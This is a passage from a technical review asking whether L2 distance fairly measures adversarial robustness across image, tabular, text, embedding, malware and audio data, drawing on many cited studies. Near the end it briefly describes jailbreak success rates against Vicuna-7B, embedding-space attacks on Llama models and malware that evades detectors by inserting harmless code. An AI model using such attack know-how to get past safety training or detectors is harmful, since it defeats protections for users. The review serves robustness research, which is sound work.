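| Attack | Mean L∞ size | Mean L2 distance | Transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 20 | 0.08 | 2.69 | 12.5% |
| PGD | 0.08 | 7.52 | 34.2% |
| Iterative attack with momentum | 0.07 | 19.8 | 94.2% |

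The L∞ sizes are almost equal, but the attack with the largest L2 distance transferred more than seven times as often as the one with the smallest. In all seven pairs of networks in the paper's appendix, the attacks with larger mean L2 distances, among the three tested, transferred more often. The attack with the smallest L2 distance would rank best in a comparison of minimum distances, but it is usually the least useful to an attacker who cannot see the target.

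The relation reverses when the image varies and the attack stays the same. Images whose adversarial examples transfer to many networks tend to need smaller perturbations, as the earlier table of clear and unclear images showed. A large distance can therefore indicate either an attack that transfers well or an image whose adversarial examples transfer poorly.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why the closest examples transfer badly. They compared the attacked network with four others trained in the same way from different random starting weights. With small L∞ budgets, a sizeable share of the successful examples hardly affected the other four. The researchers call these "adversarial bugs", meaning weaknesses specific to one set of weights. With larger budgets, most examples changed patterns that all the networks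 had learned to use, so they fooled the others too.

Examples that exploit such blind spots can also be fragile. Crawford and colleagues deliberately made CIFAR-10 examples that did not transfer to other networks, then applied small random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes. On the attacked network, about 86% returned to their correct label, whereas ordinary PGD examples kept the attacker's label 95% of the time. An attacker whose image will be cropped or resized may therefore prefer a larger perturbation, even with full access to the model.

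### When the comparison is fair

It is still reasonable to treat a larger distance as a harder attack when only the model varies. Every attacker has to change the image by at least the minimum distance, whether they have full access to the model, 500 queries, or only a transfer attack. If every image has a larger minimum distance on model A than on model B, fooling A always takes a larger perturbation than the smallest one that fools B for the same image.

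Comparing two models on the same images removes the largest source of confusion. Suppose an easy image has a distance of 0.5 on model A and 0.6 on model B, and a resistant image has 2.5 on A and 3.0 on B. B's distances are 20% larger on both images. A researcher who attacked only the resistant image on A and only the easy one on B would get 2.5 and 0.6 and conclude that A was about four times as robust.

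The attack also has to be strong, minimize L2 distance, and get about equally close to the smallest possible distance on both models. Raina and Gales found high rank correlations, which suggests that the choice of attack does not greatly change which images look hard. But they compared images on one model at a time. An attack can rank the images correctly on each of two models and still overshoot the minimum far more on one of them, for example if that model masks its gradients.

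If these conditions hold, a larger average distance supports the claim that an attacker with full access needs larger L2 changes on average to fool the model on images like those tested. Burkard and Lagesse's 15% gain in average distance from dropout supports such a claim, but only for the Carlini-Wagner attack and ten particular digits.

The result does not show that the attack took more computation, that a black-box attacker would need more queries, or that examples from other networks would transfer less often. These have to be measured separately, and they do not always increase together, as Zimmer and Karame's experiments with the learning rate showed. The extra 15% hinders an attacker only if something limits how much the image can change, such as a person who would notice a larger change or a detector that would reject it.

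## Can distances from different image datasets be compared?

L2 distance can be calculated between any two images of the same size, so Burkard and Lagesse's claim that it generalises to any dataset is true in that sense. But a distance of 2 generally does not represent the same robustness on every dataset, because the distance also depends on the number of pixel values, their scale and how far apart the dataset's classes lie.

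### Pixel scale

Distances on a 0-to-255 scale are 255 times as large as on a 0-to-1 scale, but readers can convert them if the paper states which scale it uses.

Standardisation makes distances harder to compare because it changes their scale by an amount that depends on the dataset. Before passing an image to the network, many programs subtract the dataset's average value from each colour channel and divide by the channel's standard deviation. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) uses a standard deviation of about 0.2, so some of its figures have to be multiplied by 0.2 to return to the 0-to-1 scale. A perturbation of length 0.5 on that scale has a length of about 2.5 after this standardisation, but it would have a length of about 1.7 on a dataset with a standard deviation of 0.3.

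If the channels have different standard deviations, no single factor converts standardised distances to distances on the 0-to-1 scale. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.2 for red and 0.3 for blue. Changing one red value by 0.06 gives a standardised distance of 0.30, while changing one blue value by 0.07 gives 0.23. The blue change is larger on the 0-to-1 scale but smaller after standardisation, so an attack that minimises the standardised distance may produce a different perturbation from one that minimises distance on the 0-to-1 scale. Researchers can avoid the problem by treating standardisation as the first step of the model and measuring distances before it.

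### Dimension

If every value in an image changes by the same amount, the L2 distance is proportional to the square root of the number of values. With pixel values scaled to [0, 1], changing every value by one grey level (1/255) therefore gives a distance of 0.11 on an MNIST image but 1.52 on a 224×224 colour photograph.

Enlarging two images can increase the distance between them without adding any new content. If both are made k times as wide and k times as high by repeating their pixels, each difference between them is repeated k² times. The sum of squares grows by a factor of k², and the distance by a factor of k. If the four pixels of the "light" or "dark" example form a 2×2 square, enlarging it to 4×4 doubles the length of the perturbation (0.1, 0, −0.2, −0.2) from 0.3 to 0.6, although the perturbation looks the same.

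### How far apart the classes are

Two datasets with the same pixel scale and image size can still allow very different levels of robustness. Risse and colleagues measured the distance from images in several datasets to the nearest image of another class. They scaled all pixel values to between 0 and 1 and removed duplicates and corrupted images. The table gives the smallest and largest of these distances in L2, along with half the smallest.

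| Dataset | Dimension | Smallest gap | Half the smallest gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 3.03 | 1.52 | 10.18 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 10.70 |
| German traffic signs | 3,072 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 19.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 3.61 | 1.81 | 18.57 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 12,288 | 5.24 | 2.62 | 47.49 |

If a classifier correctly labels the two closest images from different classes, their minimum adversarial distances can't both exceed half the gap between them. The straight line between the images must cross a decision boundary somewhere. If it crosses at a distance r from one image, the crossing is the gap minus r from the other, so the two minimum distances add up to no more than the gap.

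For the closest pair of traffic signs, this limit is 0.45, so no classifier can label both correctly and keep both labels against every perturbation of length 0.5, the usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, whose images are the same size, the limit is 1.81. Some pairs of different traffic signs differ by no more than 0.07 in any pixel value, probably because the photographs are very dark or have little contrast.

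The limit applies only to the closest pair, and most images allow larger perturbations. Risse and colleagues conclude that researchers must choose a budget to suit the dataset.

### Dividing by the square root of the dimension

The usual correction for image size is to divide the L2 distance by √d, where d is the number of values in the image. This gives the root-mean-square change per value, and it works well for the standard budgets. The ImageNet budget of 3.0 is six times the CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, but they allow similar changes per value, at 2.0 and 2.3 grey levels out of 255.

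For this reason, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues recommend increasing L2 budgets in proportion to √d. They show that this scaling also preserves the average ratio of image length to perturbation length, and suggest that it could correspond to a constant threshold of human perception.

The two budgets agree closely mainly because of how researchers chose them, and this doesn't make them equally demanding. In tests by Scionis and colleagues, half of the ten ImageNet models kept less than 5% accuracy at 3.0, while many CIFAR-10 models kept more than 60% at 0.5. Some of this difference may arise because all ten ImageNet models had trained against L∞ attacks. The ImageNet budget also varies between papers. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) uses 2, or 1.3 grey levels per value.

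The same paper explains why no way of adjusting the L2 budget for image size is fully satisfactory. If the budget stays the same as images grow, the average change allowed per value shrinks and the attacker becomes weaker. If the budget grows with √d, the attacker can make larger changes in one place. An attacker can switch nine values from black to white with a budget of 3.0, but not even one with a budget of 0.5.

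Dividing by √d also assumes that the extra coordinates differ between images as much as the original ones, as they do when pixels are repeated. If you instead pad 28×28 digits to 56×56 with a plain border, the L2 distance between any two digits stays the same but √d doubles, so the corrected distance halves.

The choice between raw and corrected distances can reverse a comparison, as the AlexNet figures from Szegedy and colleagues showed. Bell (2024) repeated their attack in *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*. The average root-mean-square change was 0.089 for an MNIST network and 0.0107 for VGG16, an ImageNet network, so the MNIST network looks about eight times as robust. But the ImageNet network looks more robust by the corresponding L2 distances, which are 2.5 on MNIST and between 4.1 and 4.7 on ImageNet, depending on whether the photographs were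 224 or 256 pixels wide.

### Dividing by the distance between classes

Another option is to express an adversarial distance as a share of the gap between classes. Rescaling pixel values, repeating pixels or adding a plain border doesn't change this share, because it affects both equally.

The next table converts the gaps measured by Risse and colleagues to grey levels per value. The last column shows how much of the smallest gap a perturbation would cover if its root-mean-square size were 2.3 grey levels, the same as the CIFAR-10 budget.

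| Dataset | Smallest gap, grey levels per value | Largest gap, grey levels per value | Share of the smallest gap covered by 2.3 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 27.6 | 92.7 | 8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 18.2 | 97.4 | 13% |
| German traffic signs | 4.1 | 89.9 | 56% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16.6 | 85.4 | 14% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 12.1 | 109.2 | 19% |

The raw values of the largest gaps differ by a factor of nearly five, but dividing by √d brings them to within 30% of each other. The smallest gaps still differ by a factor of almost seven. The correction therefore accounts fairly well for image size, but it does not account for how close the most similar images of different classes are.

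The smallest gap is an unreliable measure, though, because it depends on a single pair of images. One mislabelled near-duplicate could bring it close to zero. Adding images to the sample can shrink the gap but never widen it, and the samples here range from 10,000 images to about 98,000. The median distance to the nearest image of another class would be more stable. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* used an average in a similar way in its 2015 definition of a fragile classifier.

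Any such gap can also overstate how much an image can change before a classifier should label it differently. It is the distance to an existing picture of something else, but a person might turn a 1 into a 7 with a smaller change than the distance to the nearest 7 in the dataset.

### Does higher dimension itself make classifiers easier to fool?

Researchers have had more success making classifiers robust on MNIST than on ImageNet, and some suspected that the number of pixels was the reason. Two 2018 papers each give a different explanation.

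Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trace the problem to the weights networks start with. Before training, programs usually give each unit random weights whose variance is inversely proportional to its number of inputs, which keeps signals at roughly the same strength from layer to layer. If a unit is connected to all d pixel values, a typical weight has a size of about 1/√d. When an attacker changes every value by ε in the direction that raises the unit's output, each change adds about ε/√d, for a total of about ε√d. The same change per value therefore has a greater effect on a larger image.

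The researchers proved that this relation holds at the start of training for a wide class of ReLU networks, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged. The proof does not cover residual networks, which have connections that skip layers.

At the start of training, the L2 norm of each logit's gradient doesn't depend on d. For logit gaps of similar size, the first-order estimate of the minimum L2 distance needed to fool the network is therefore about the same for small and large images. But enlarging images by repeating pixels increases the L2 distances between them in proportion to √d, so the estimated minimum becomes smaller relative to those distances.

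To see whether this persists after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, then trained networks with the same number of parameters at each size. Accuracy on unmodified images was the same at every size, but networks trained on larger images were more vulnerable to attacks with a fixed L∞ limit. The L1 norm of the loss gradient, which determines the first-order effect of such an attack, grew in proportion to √d. Stronger adversarial training reduced the effect and eventually removed it.

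Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, asked what even the best possible classifier could achieve. They considered a class to which the classifier assigns no more than half of all possible images. A random image from that class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within ε, with a probability of at least

1 − U × e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

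This version includes a correction from *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. U is the highest probability density of the class, which equals 1 if the class is spread evenly over all possible images. In that case, at least 99.3% of images are either misclassified or have an adversarial example within a distance of 1, whatever the dimension. A distance of 1 is a root-mean-square change of 9 grey levels on a 28×28 grey image but only 0.7 on a 224×224 colour image, so robustness, measured as change per value, would inevitably fall as images grew.

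Real images are spread very unevenly because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. This makes U very large, and U can grow with the dimension. Shafahi and colleagues proved that when MNIST digits are enlarged k times by repeating pixels, the growth in U exactly cancels the effect of dimension. If every classifier for the original digits has adversarial examples within ε for a given share of images, then every classifier for the enlarged digits has them within kε for at least the same share, and the converse also holds.

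This is because a classifier for either size can be converted into one for the other. To classify an enlarged digit, a program can average each block of k×k pixels and pass the result to a classifier for the original size. Averaging shortens any perturbation by at least a factor of k, so an attacker needs a perturbation at least k times as long as the original-size classifier would require. To classify an original digit, a program can enlarge it and pass it to a classifier for enlarged digits.

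A good classifier for large images therefore exists, but ordinary training may not produce it. In the "light" or "dark" example, a classifier for the enlarged 4×4 image can average each 2×2 block and add the four averages. Its minimum distance is 0.2, twice the original 0.1. Another classifier could add only the top-left pixel of each block. It gives every enlarged image the same correct label, but its minimum distance is still 0.1. Ordinary training selects for correct labels, so it could produce either classifier.

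The MNIST experiments by Shafahi and colleagues fit this account. Networks with ordinary training became far more vulnerable when the digits were enlarged. After adversarial training, the robustness curve doubled in width each time the digits were enlarged, first from 28×28 to 56×56 and then to 112×112.

The researchers also compared the 56×56 digits with CIFAR-10. Both datasets have ten classes, and their dimensions are almost the same (3,136 and 3,072). The CIFAR-10 classifiers were much more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. Dimension can't explain this difference, and the researchers attribute it largely to the greater complexity of the CIFAR-10 photographs.

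The two papers agree that ordinary training makes poor use of larger images and that adversarial training can correct this, at least when the extra pixels are copies of existing ones. They differ mainly in how much of the problem they attribute to the data. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues expect higher resolution to help a good classifier, and they tested this on about 80,000 ImageNet photographs of 256×256 pixels in 12 classes. After adversarial training, networks balanced accuracy and robustness better on the full-size photographs than on smaller versions of them.

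### Later tests of dimension

More recent work confirms that networks with larger inputs are often more vulnerable. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) compares the number of pixel values with the intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways the images vary. Adding grey borders to MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images made networks more vulnerable, even though the borders contain no information. Networks that distinguished dogs from churches also became more vulnerable as the image width rose from 64 to 320 pixels, while the estimated intrinsic dimension stayed the same.

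*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that adversarial examples exist for convolutional ReLU networks with random weights, for any fixed number of layers and any width. This supports the view that networks are vulnerable before they learn anything, but the proof doesn't cover trained networks.

Part of the effect arises because extra pixels give an attacker more freedom. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) tested systems that detect unfamiliar images and enlarge 32×32 pictures before processing them. Attacks were less effective when they changed the small picture than when they changed the enlarged one. Enlargement makes changes to the small picture smooth, so they can't include the fine detail that an attacker can add directly to the enlarged picture.

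The largest of these tests is *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026). The researchers shrank high-resolution images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, so the larger versions contained real detail. The images were photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated pictures, which the networks had to sort by the program that made them. They trained 192 networks, covering four architectures with and without three defences.

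For each network, they found the mean squared change per value that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. As image width rose from 64 to 400 pixels, this figure for the most robust network at each size fell by a factor of about 6 on food images and more than 20 on generated images. Its square root, the root-mean-square change, fell by factors of 2.4 and 4.8. The table converts the results to grey levels and L2 distances.

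| Width in pixels | Food: grey levels per value | Food: L2 distance | Generated pictures: grey levels per value | Generated pictures: L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4.53 | 1.97 | 2.15 | 0.93 |
| 128 | 3.11 | 2.71 | 1.56 | 1.36 |
| 256 | 2.37 | 4.12 | 0.65 | 1.13 |
| 400 | 1.92 | 5.22 | 0.45 | 1.22 |

The food networks became less robust per value but more robust in L2 distance, which rose by a factor of 2.6. It would have risen by a factor of 6.25 if it had grown in proportion to the width. On the generated pictures, the L2 distance hardly changed beyond 128 pixels. Whether larger images are easier to attack therefore depends on the measure.

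A larger network input can't be the whole explanation. One of the four architectures, which uses the CLIP image model, resizes every picture to 224×224 pixels before processing it. Without a defence, the change per value needed to fool this architecture on food images still fell by a factor of 2.6 from the smallest image size to the largest.

The researchers also examined whether the theorem by Shafahi and colleagues could explain the trend. They estimated how much of the space of possible images each class occupies and found that this share shrinks at least exponentially as the dimension grows. This makes U so large that the guaranteed probability falls below zero, which means the theorem gives no useful bound for these images. They did not determine whether the trend comes mainly from the geometry of the data or from the networks' architecture.

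### Do rankings of models carry over?

Even if the distances can't be compared, models might rank in the same order on every dataset. The 2026 experiments support this for training methods but not for architectures. Adversarial training produced the most robust network in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and image size. The exception was the generated pictures at 400 pixels, where a CLIP network that compressed its inputs as JPEGs was the most robust.

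The most robust architecture varied much more. It was ResNet-50 at every size on food, but on the generated pictures it was MobileNet at the two smaller sizes, EfficientNet at 256 pixels and CLIP at 400. Among the adversarially trained models at 400 pixels, fooling ResNet-50 on food took 4.4 times the L2 distance needed to fool EfficientNet, while on the generated pictures fooling EfficientNet took 2.6 times the distance needed to fool ResNet-50. The images had the same dimension and pixel scale in both cases, so no correction for size could make the two rankings agree.

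Smaller differences between models are even less likely to hold on another dataset. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* compares ConvNeXt and XCiT, two families of image networks, at an L∞ budget of 8/255. The ImageNet models received further adversarial training on each of the other datasets.

| Dataset | Small XCiT | Small ConvNeXt | Large XCiT | Large ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
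| ImageNet | 25.0% | 29.6% | 28.7% | 33.2% |
| Flowers-102 | 47.9% | 50.9% | – | 54.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 32.2% | 32.3% | 35.1% | 34.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.1% | 56.0% | 57.6% | 58.2% |

ConvNeXt's robust accuracy under L∞ was more than four points higher than XCiT's on ImageNet, and it kept most of that lead on Flowers-102, which has images of the same size. On the small CIFAR images, the gaps were less than one point, and XCiT was ahead in two of the four comparisons. These L∞ results don't show how L2 distances would rank the same models.

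An attack's results can also depend on image size. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) tested a detector of adversarial examples on ImageNet and on photographs of faces at several resolutions. The detector became better at spotting images from PGD and AutoAttack as the images grew, but DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner remained as effective on larger images as on smaller ones. The paper warns that results from small CIFAR-10 images may not apply to more complex problems.

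The ratio of two models' distances on the same images is easier to compare across datasets than the distances themselves, because pixel scale and dimension cancel out. The ratio can still vary widely between datasets. At 400 pixels, adversarial training increased ResNet-50's L2 distance by a factor of 5.7 on the food images but only 2.0 on the generated images.

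## Does the measure work on data other than images?

The L2 formula needs only two lists of numbers of the same length. Siedel and colleagues define adversarial distance for any classifier whose inputs are lists of real numbers, although they tested it only on images, and Burkard and Lagesse concluded that it generalises to any dataset. For the result to be meaningful, though, the data must meet three conditions:

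- Each coordinate is a quantity, so the difference between two values has a size.
- All coordinates share a unit, or have units that people can sensibly trade against each other.
- The points between two valid inputs are also valid inputs.

Images meet all three conditions. Every pixel value measures brightness on the same scale, and any blend of two photographs is also an image once its pixel values are rounded. Most other kinds of data fail at least one.

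### Units in a table

Suppose a bank's classifier uses an applicant's age and income. One perturbation adds 5 years to the age and another adds $4,000 to the income. In the bank's data, ages run from 18 to 98, with a standard deviation of 15 years. Incomes run from $0 to $1,000,000 because of one very high earner, but their standard deviation is only $10,000.

| Scaling | L2 size, age + 5 years | L2 size, income + $4,000 | Smaller change |
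|---|---|---|---|
| Years and dollars | 5 | 4,000 | Age |
| Years and thousands of dollars | 5 | 4 | Income |
| Each column rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 0.063 | 0.004 | Income |
| Each column divided by its standard deviation | 0.33 | 0.40 | Age |

Writing income in thousands of dollars changes which perturbation is smaller, although the applicant and the classifier are the same. Rescaling removes the effect of the currency unit, but the two usual methods still give different results here. The one high earner widens the income range so much that ordinary changes in income are tiny on the 0-to-1 scale.

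Neither method measures how hard a change is for an attacker to make or for a bank clerk to notice. A weighted distance can account for this by multiplying each difference by a weight before squaring it. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) describes LowProFool, an attack that uses such a distance. It gives more weight to columns that experts consider important, so it mostly changes the others. The weights are a matter of judgement, and two teams that choose different weights will get different distances for the same model.

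### Categories

Many columns in a table hold categories, such as occupation or marital status. Programs usually store these in one-hot form, with one 0-or-1 column per category and a single 1 in each row. If the categories are nurse, sailor and teacher, nurse is stored as (1, 0, 0) and sailor as (0, 1, 0).

Swapping any category for any other changes two values by 1 each, so its L2 size is always √2, or about 1.41. If the numeric columns run from 0 to 1, moving one of them across its entire range has an L2 size of only 1. In *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, He, Stevens and colleagues (2025) point out that this imbalance forces an attack either to leave most categories unchanged or to make very large perturbations.

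The L2 distance between two categories also depends on how they are stored. Changing a yes-or-no answer gives a distance of 1 if the answer occupies one column and 1.41 if it occupies two. An ordinary gradient attack can also stop at a point that isn't a valid category. If a nurse is stored as (1, 0, 0) and a sailor as (0, 1, 0), the attack can start from the nurse and stop halfway, at (0.5, 0.5, 0), for a distance of 0.71.

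### TabAttackBench

*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) measured L2 distances on 11 tabular datasets, eight purely numeric and three with both numbers and categories. The researchers scaled numeric columns to between 0 and 1 and one-hot encoded the categories. They attacked four models: logistic regression, a standard neural network and two transformers designed for tables. Three of their attacks (the one-step gradient attack, the basic iterative method and PGD) limit the L∞ size of the perturbation, and two (DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner) search for a small L2 distance.

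The average distances vary widely across datasets, attacks and models. On Higgs, a dataset of particle collisions, every combination of attack and model gave an average between 0.01 and 0.25. On Adult, a set of census records, the averages ranged from 0.00 to 4.42.

Much of this spread may have little to do with robustness. The paper gives 0.3 as the standard budget for the three L∞ attacks. For data with d columns, that budget limits the L2 distance to 0.3 × √d, but several of the published PGD distances are larger.

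| Dataset | Columns after encoding | Largest L2 size at an L∞ budget of 0.3 | A published PGD distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoneme (speech sounds) | 5 | 0.67 | 1.27 |
| BreastCancer | 30 | 1.64 | 2.11 |
| COMPAS (criminal defendants) | 58 | 2.28 | 3.14 |
| Adult | 105 | 3.07 | 4.42 |

These four distances cannot come from a budget of 0.3. On Higgs, by contrast, that budget would allow distances up to 1.59, but the L∞ attacks reached only 0.19 to 0.25 even though they changed nearly every column. The researchers also chose a separate budget for each combination of attack, model and dataset, and the published distances may reflect those budgets.

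The smallest distances are also misleading, because they can come from failed attacks. Against logistic regression on the phoneme data, the Carlini-Wagner attack modified none of the columns, so its average distance was zero. The paper presents this as exceptional closeness, but the attack had failed. It had only 10 optimisation steps in each of 10 rounds, far fewer than Carlini and Wagner used.

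Most of the attacks also changed few categories, if any. In the Adult dataset, 99 of the 105 encoded columns hold categories. Against the three neural networks, every attack except PGD changed most of the numeric columns but at most 1% of the categorical ones. The resulting distances are little help in judging whether a change of occupation or marital status would fool the model.

### Invalid rows

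Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) show in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* how much invalid values can distort a test. They attacked a classifier that detects network intrusions from two numeric columns and two categorical columns, protocol and connection state. Their tool, AURORA, combines a scaled Euclidean distance for the numeric columns with a count of changed one-hot values, so each category change adds 2 to the count.

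| Attack | Predictions changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump, unrestricted | 81.8% | 147.22 |
| HopSkipJump, results converted to valid rows | 42.9% | 4.0 |
| A2PM, an attack suited to tables | 89.2% | 2.05 |

When run without restrictions, HopSkipJump, a decision-based attack from image research, put values as high as 247,739 in columns where only 0 and 1 are meaningful. AURORA gives such examples little weight, so the model scored 73 out of 100 for robustness against the strongest unrestricted attacks, but 13 against the strongest attacks that produced valid rows. A tester who used only the image attacks would have concluded that the model was robust.

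On this dataset, AURORA starts to discount an example at a distance of about 4.03, of which 4 is an allowance for swapping both categories. This cut-off catches impossible values, but it accepts a row in which every category has changed.

### Columns that constrain one another

In a table, every value in a row can be valid while the row as a whole is impossible. Suppose a loan has monthly payments of $100 for 12 months and a total of $1,200. Raising only the monthly payment by $1 gives an L2 distance of 1, but the 12 payments no longer add up to the total. If the term stays at 12 months, the total has to rise by $12, and the distance becomes √(1 + 144), or about 12. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review, concludes that Lp limits work less well on tables than on images because even a minimal change can break a business rule.

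*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) describes CaFA, an attack on tabular classifiers that makes each perturbed row follow rules about its values. The rules set the type and range of each column and exclude combinations of values that never occur together in the data. CaFA perturbs a row column by column, then checks the result with a logic solver. If the row breaks a rule, CaFA adjusts some of the columns until the row complies. A rule that excludes a combination can be wrong, since the combination may be missing from the sample by chance.

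Mahalanobis distance is a less strict alternative that treats unusual combinations as larger changes:

Mahalanobis distance = √( δᵀ V⁻¹ δ )

The Mahalanobis distance uses the covariance matrix V, which records how much each column varies and how the columns vary together. Suppose two standardised columns have a correlation of 0.9. Raising both by 1 and raising one by 1 while lowering the other by 1 have the same L2 size, 1.41. Their Mahalanobis sizes are 1.03 and 4.47, because the two columns usually rise and fall together. Changing a column's unit doesn't affect the Mahalanobis distance, so it also solves the problem with income in dollars. It doesn't guarantee a valid row, because it measures how unusual a change is, not whether the change is possible.

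*TabAttackBench* uses Mahalanobis distance to flag adversarial rows that lie outside the normal range of the data. On the BreastCancer data, it flagged between 67% and 93% of the rows from the two L2 attacks, so minimising L2 distance did not keep those rows realistic.

He, Stevens and colleagues instead trained a network to compress each row into 8 or 16 numbers and to rebuild a row from them. They searched for a small L2 change in the compressed numbers. On a dataset of phishing websites, all the rows from two ordinary gradient attacks were outliers, compared with 8% to 18% of those from the new attack. The outlier test favours the new attack because it uses the same compressed numbers that the attack tries to keep close. The method also needs enough data to learn from. On a credit dataset with 1,000 rows, the new attack succeeded at most 13.4% of the time, while the ordinary attacks succeeded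 at least 87.8% of the time.

### Text as a sequence of edits

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has an identification number. The numbers are only labels, so token 501 is no more similar to token 500 than to token 9,000. The L2 distance between two lists of these numbers therefore does not measure how different the texts are.

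Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into another. It always gives a valid count, but one edit can matter far more than another. Inserting "not" takes one edit and can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a faithful paraphrase may take ten.

The distance between two texts also depends on whether edits are counted in characters or tokens. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that change how a model splits a text into tokens without changing any characters, so the distance is zero in characters but not in tokens. For example, "revolution" can be one token or the four tokens "re", "v", "ol" and "ution". On questions about the letters in words, such attacks cut the accuracy of a small Llama model from 94% to 6.1%. After training on randomly split text, a model still had 69.6%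 accuracy under attack.

Edit counts are related to L2 distance because, if each token is a one-hot vector, replacing k tokens produces an L2 distance of √(2k). Steger and colleagues proved a bound with the same factor on how much k token edits can change the output of a one-layer transformer.

An attacker who has to submit real text cannot follow a gradient to the nearest adversarial example. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) notes that practical attacks check a finite list of paraphrases one by one. Finding a successful paraphrase gives an upper bound on the minimum edit distance, but failure only rules out the paraphrases on the list. For very small edits, the attacker can check every variant. A ten-word sentence with 20 possible substitutes per word has only 200 variants with one word replaced, but 960,000 with three words replaced.

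### Distances inside a language model

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, so L2 distance can be computed between embeddings. But a vocabulary has a limited number of tokens, so almost no points in the embedding space correspond to text. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measured the spacing between all 30,522 token embeddings in BERT-tiny, a small language model. The closest two are 0.030 apart in L∞, and the paper's perturbations are at most 0.002, so none of them can turn one token into another.

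Such perturbations can still do a lot of damage. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, perturbed the embeddings of prompts to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with a total L2 budget of 0.1 per prompt. When they matched each altered embedding to the most similar token, they recovered the original text every time. In a separate test, PGD on the embeddings reduced a fine-tuned model's average score across six language tasks from 53.2 to 32.3. These attacks work only if the attacker can write directly to the model's embeddings, as someone running a downloaded model can.

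Researchers also use L2 limits in embedding space for training. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, trained language models to refuse harmful requests even when each token's embedding had moved by up to 0.05. They then tested the models with jailbreaks, which are real text prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. For Vicuna-7B, the success rate of one well-known jailbreak method fell from 84.6% to 12.6%. The training also made the model less useful. Before it, judges preferred the model's answers to a reference model's 76.9% of the time, and afterward they did so 36.7% of the time.

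Training within an L2 limit on embeddings can protect against attacks in text, but the limit can't be converted into a number of changed words. Fu and Wang prove that training with a larger limit lowers a bound on the model's error under attack. Their proof covers simplified transformers with continuous inputs, so it doesn't address the gaps between tokens.

Three features make these limits hard to compare:

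- **What the limit covers.** Fu and Wang's 0.05 applies to each token, so a 100-token prompt can move by 0.05 × √100 = 0.5 in total. Liu, Yu and colleagues allow 0.1 for the whole prompt.
- **The layer.** *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses a limit of 6.0 on changes at the embedding and at layers 8, 16 and 24. The same limit can be strict at one layer and loose at another if the typical length of the vectors differs.
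- **The model's internal scale.** In a simple network, multiplying all the embeddings by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves every output unchanged, but it makes every embedding distance ten times as large.

Dividing by the spacing between tokens removes this last effect. In BERT-tiny, the perturbations of 0.001 to 0.002 are 1% to 2% of the median distance from a token to its nearest neighbour.

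### Software

A malware detector may represent an app as a list of 0s and 1s that record whether the app requests a certain permission, calls a certain function or contains a certain web address. Changing k of these features gives an L2 distance of √k, so the distance gives the same information as the number of features changed.

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury et al., 2020) distinguishes the feature space, which contains these lists, from the problem space, which contains the programs themselves. An attack in feature space finds a list that the detector labels harmless. The attacker then needs a program that matches this list and still works, which may not exist. For example, malware that makes money by sending text messages stops working if the list drops the permission to send them.

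Editing the program first avoids this problem, but it also causes unwanted changes. Suppose an attacker wants to add one feature and has to insert working code that adds 20 others. The L2 distance rises from 1 to √21, or about 4.6. Pierazzi and colleagues call these extra features side-effect features. They require that an attack use changes the attacker can make, preserve what the program does, look plausible and survive attempts to remove the added code. Their attack on Android malware detectors inserted code from harmless apps.

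An attacker may therefore find a large distance easy to achieve, by adding plenty of unused code, and a small one impossible. A better measure is the total effort the edits require. *Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees* represents the allowed edits as a network of steps, each weighted by effort, and searches for the route to a wrong label with the lowest total. Under suitable conditions, the search finds the true minimum.

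### Audio

Digital audio meets all three conditions. A recording is a list of air-pressure samples in the same unit, and any blend of two recordings of equal length is also a recording. But L2 distance depends on the length of the recording and doesn't account for how loud the original is.

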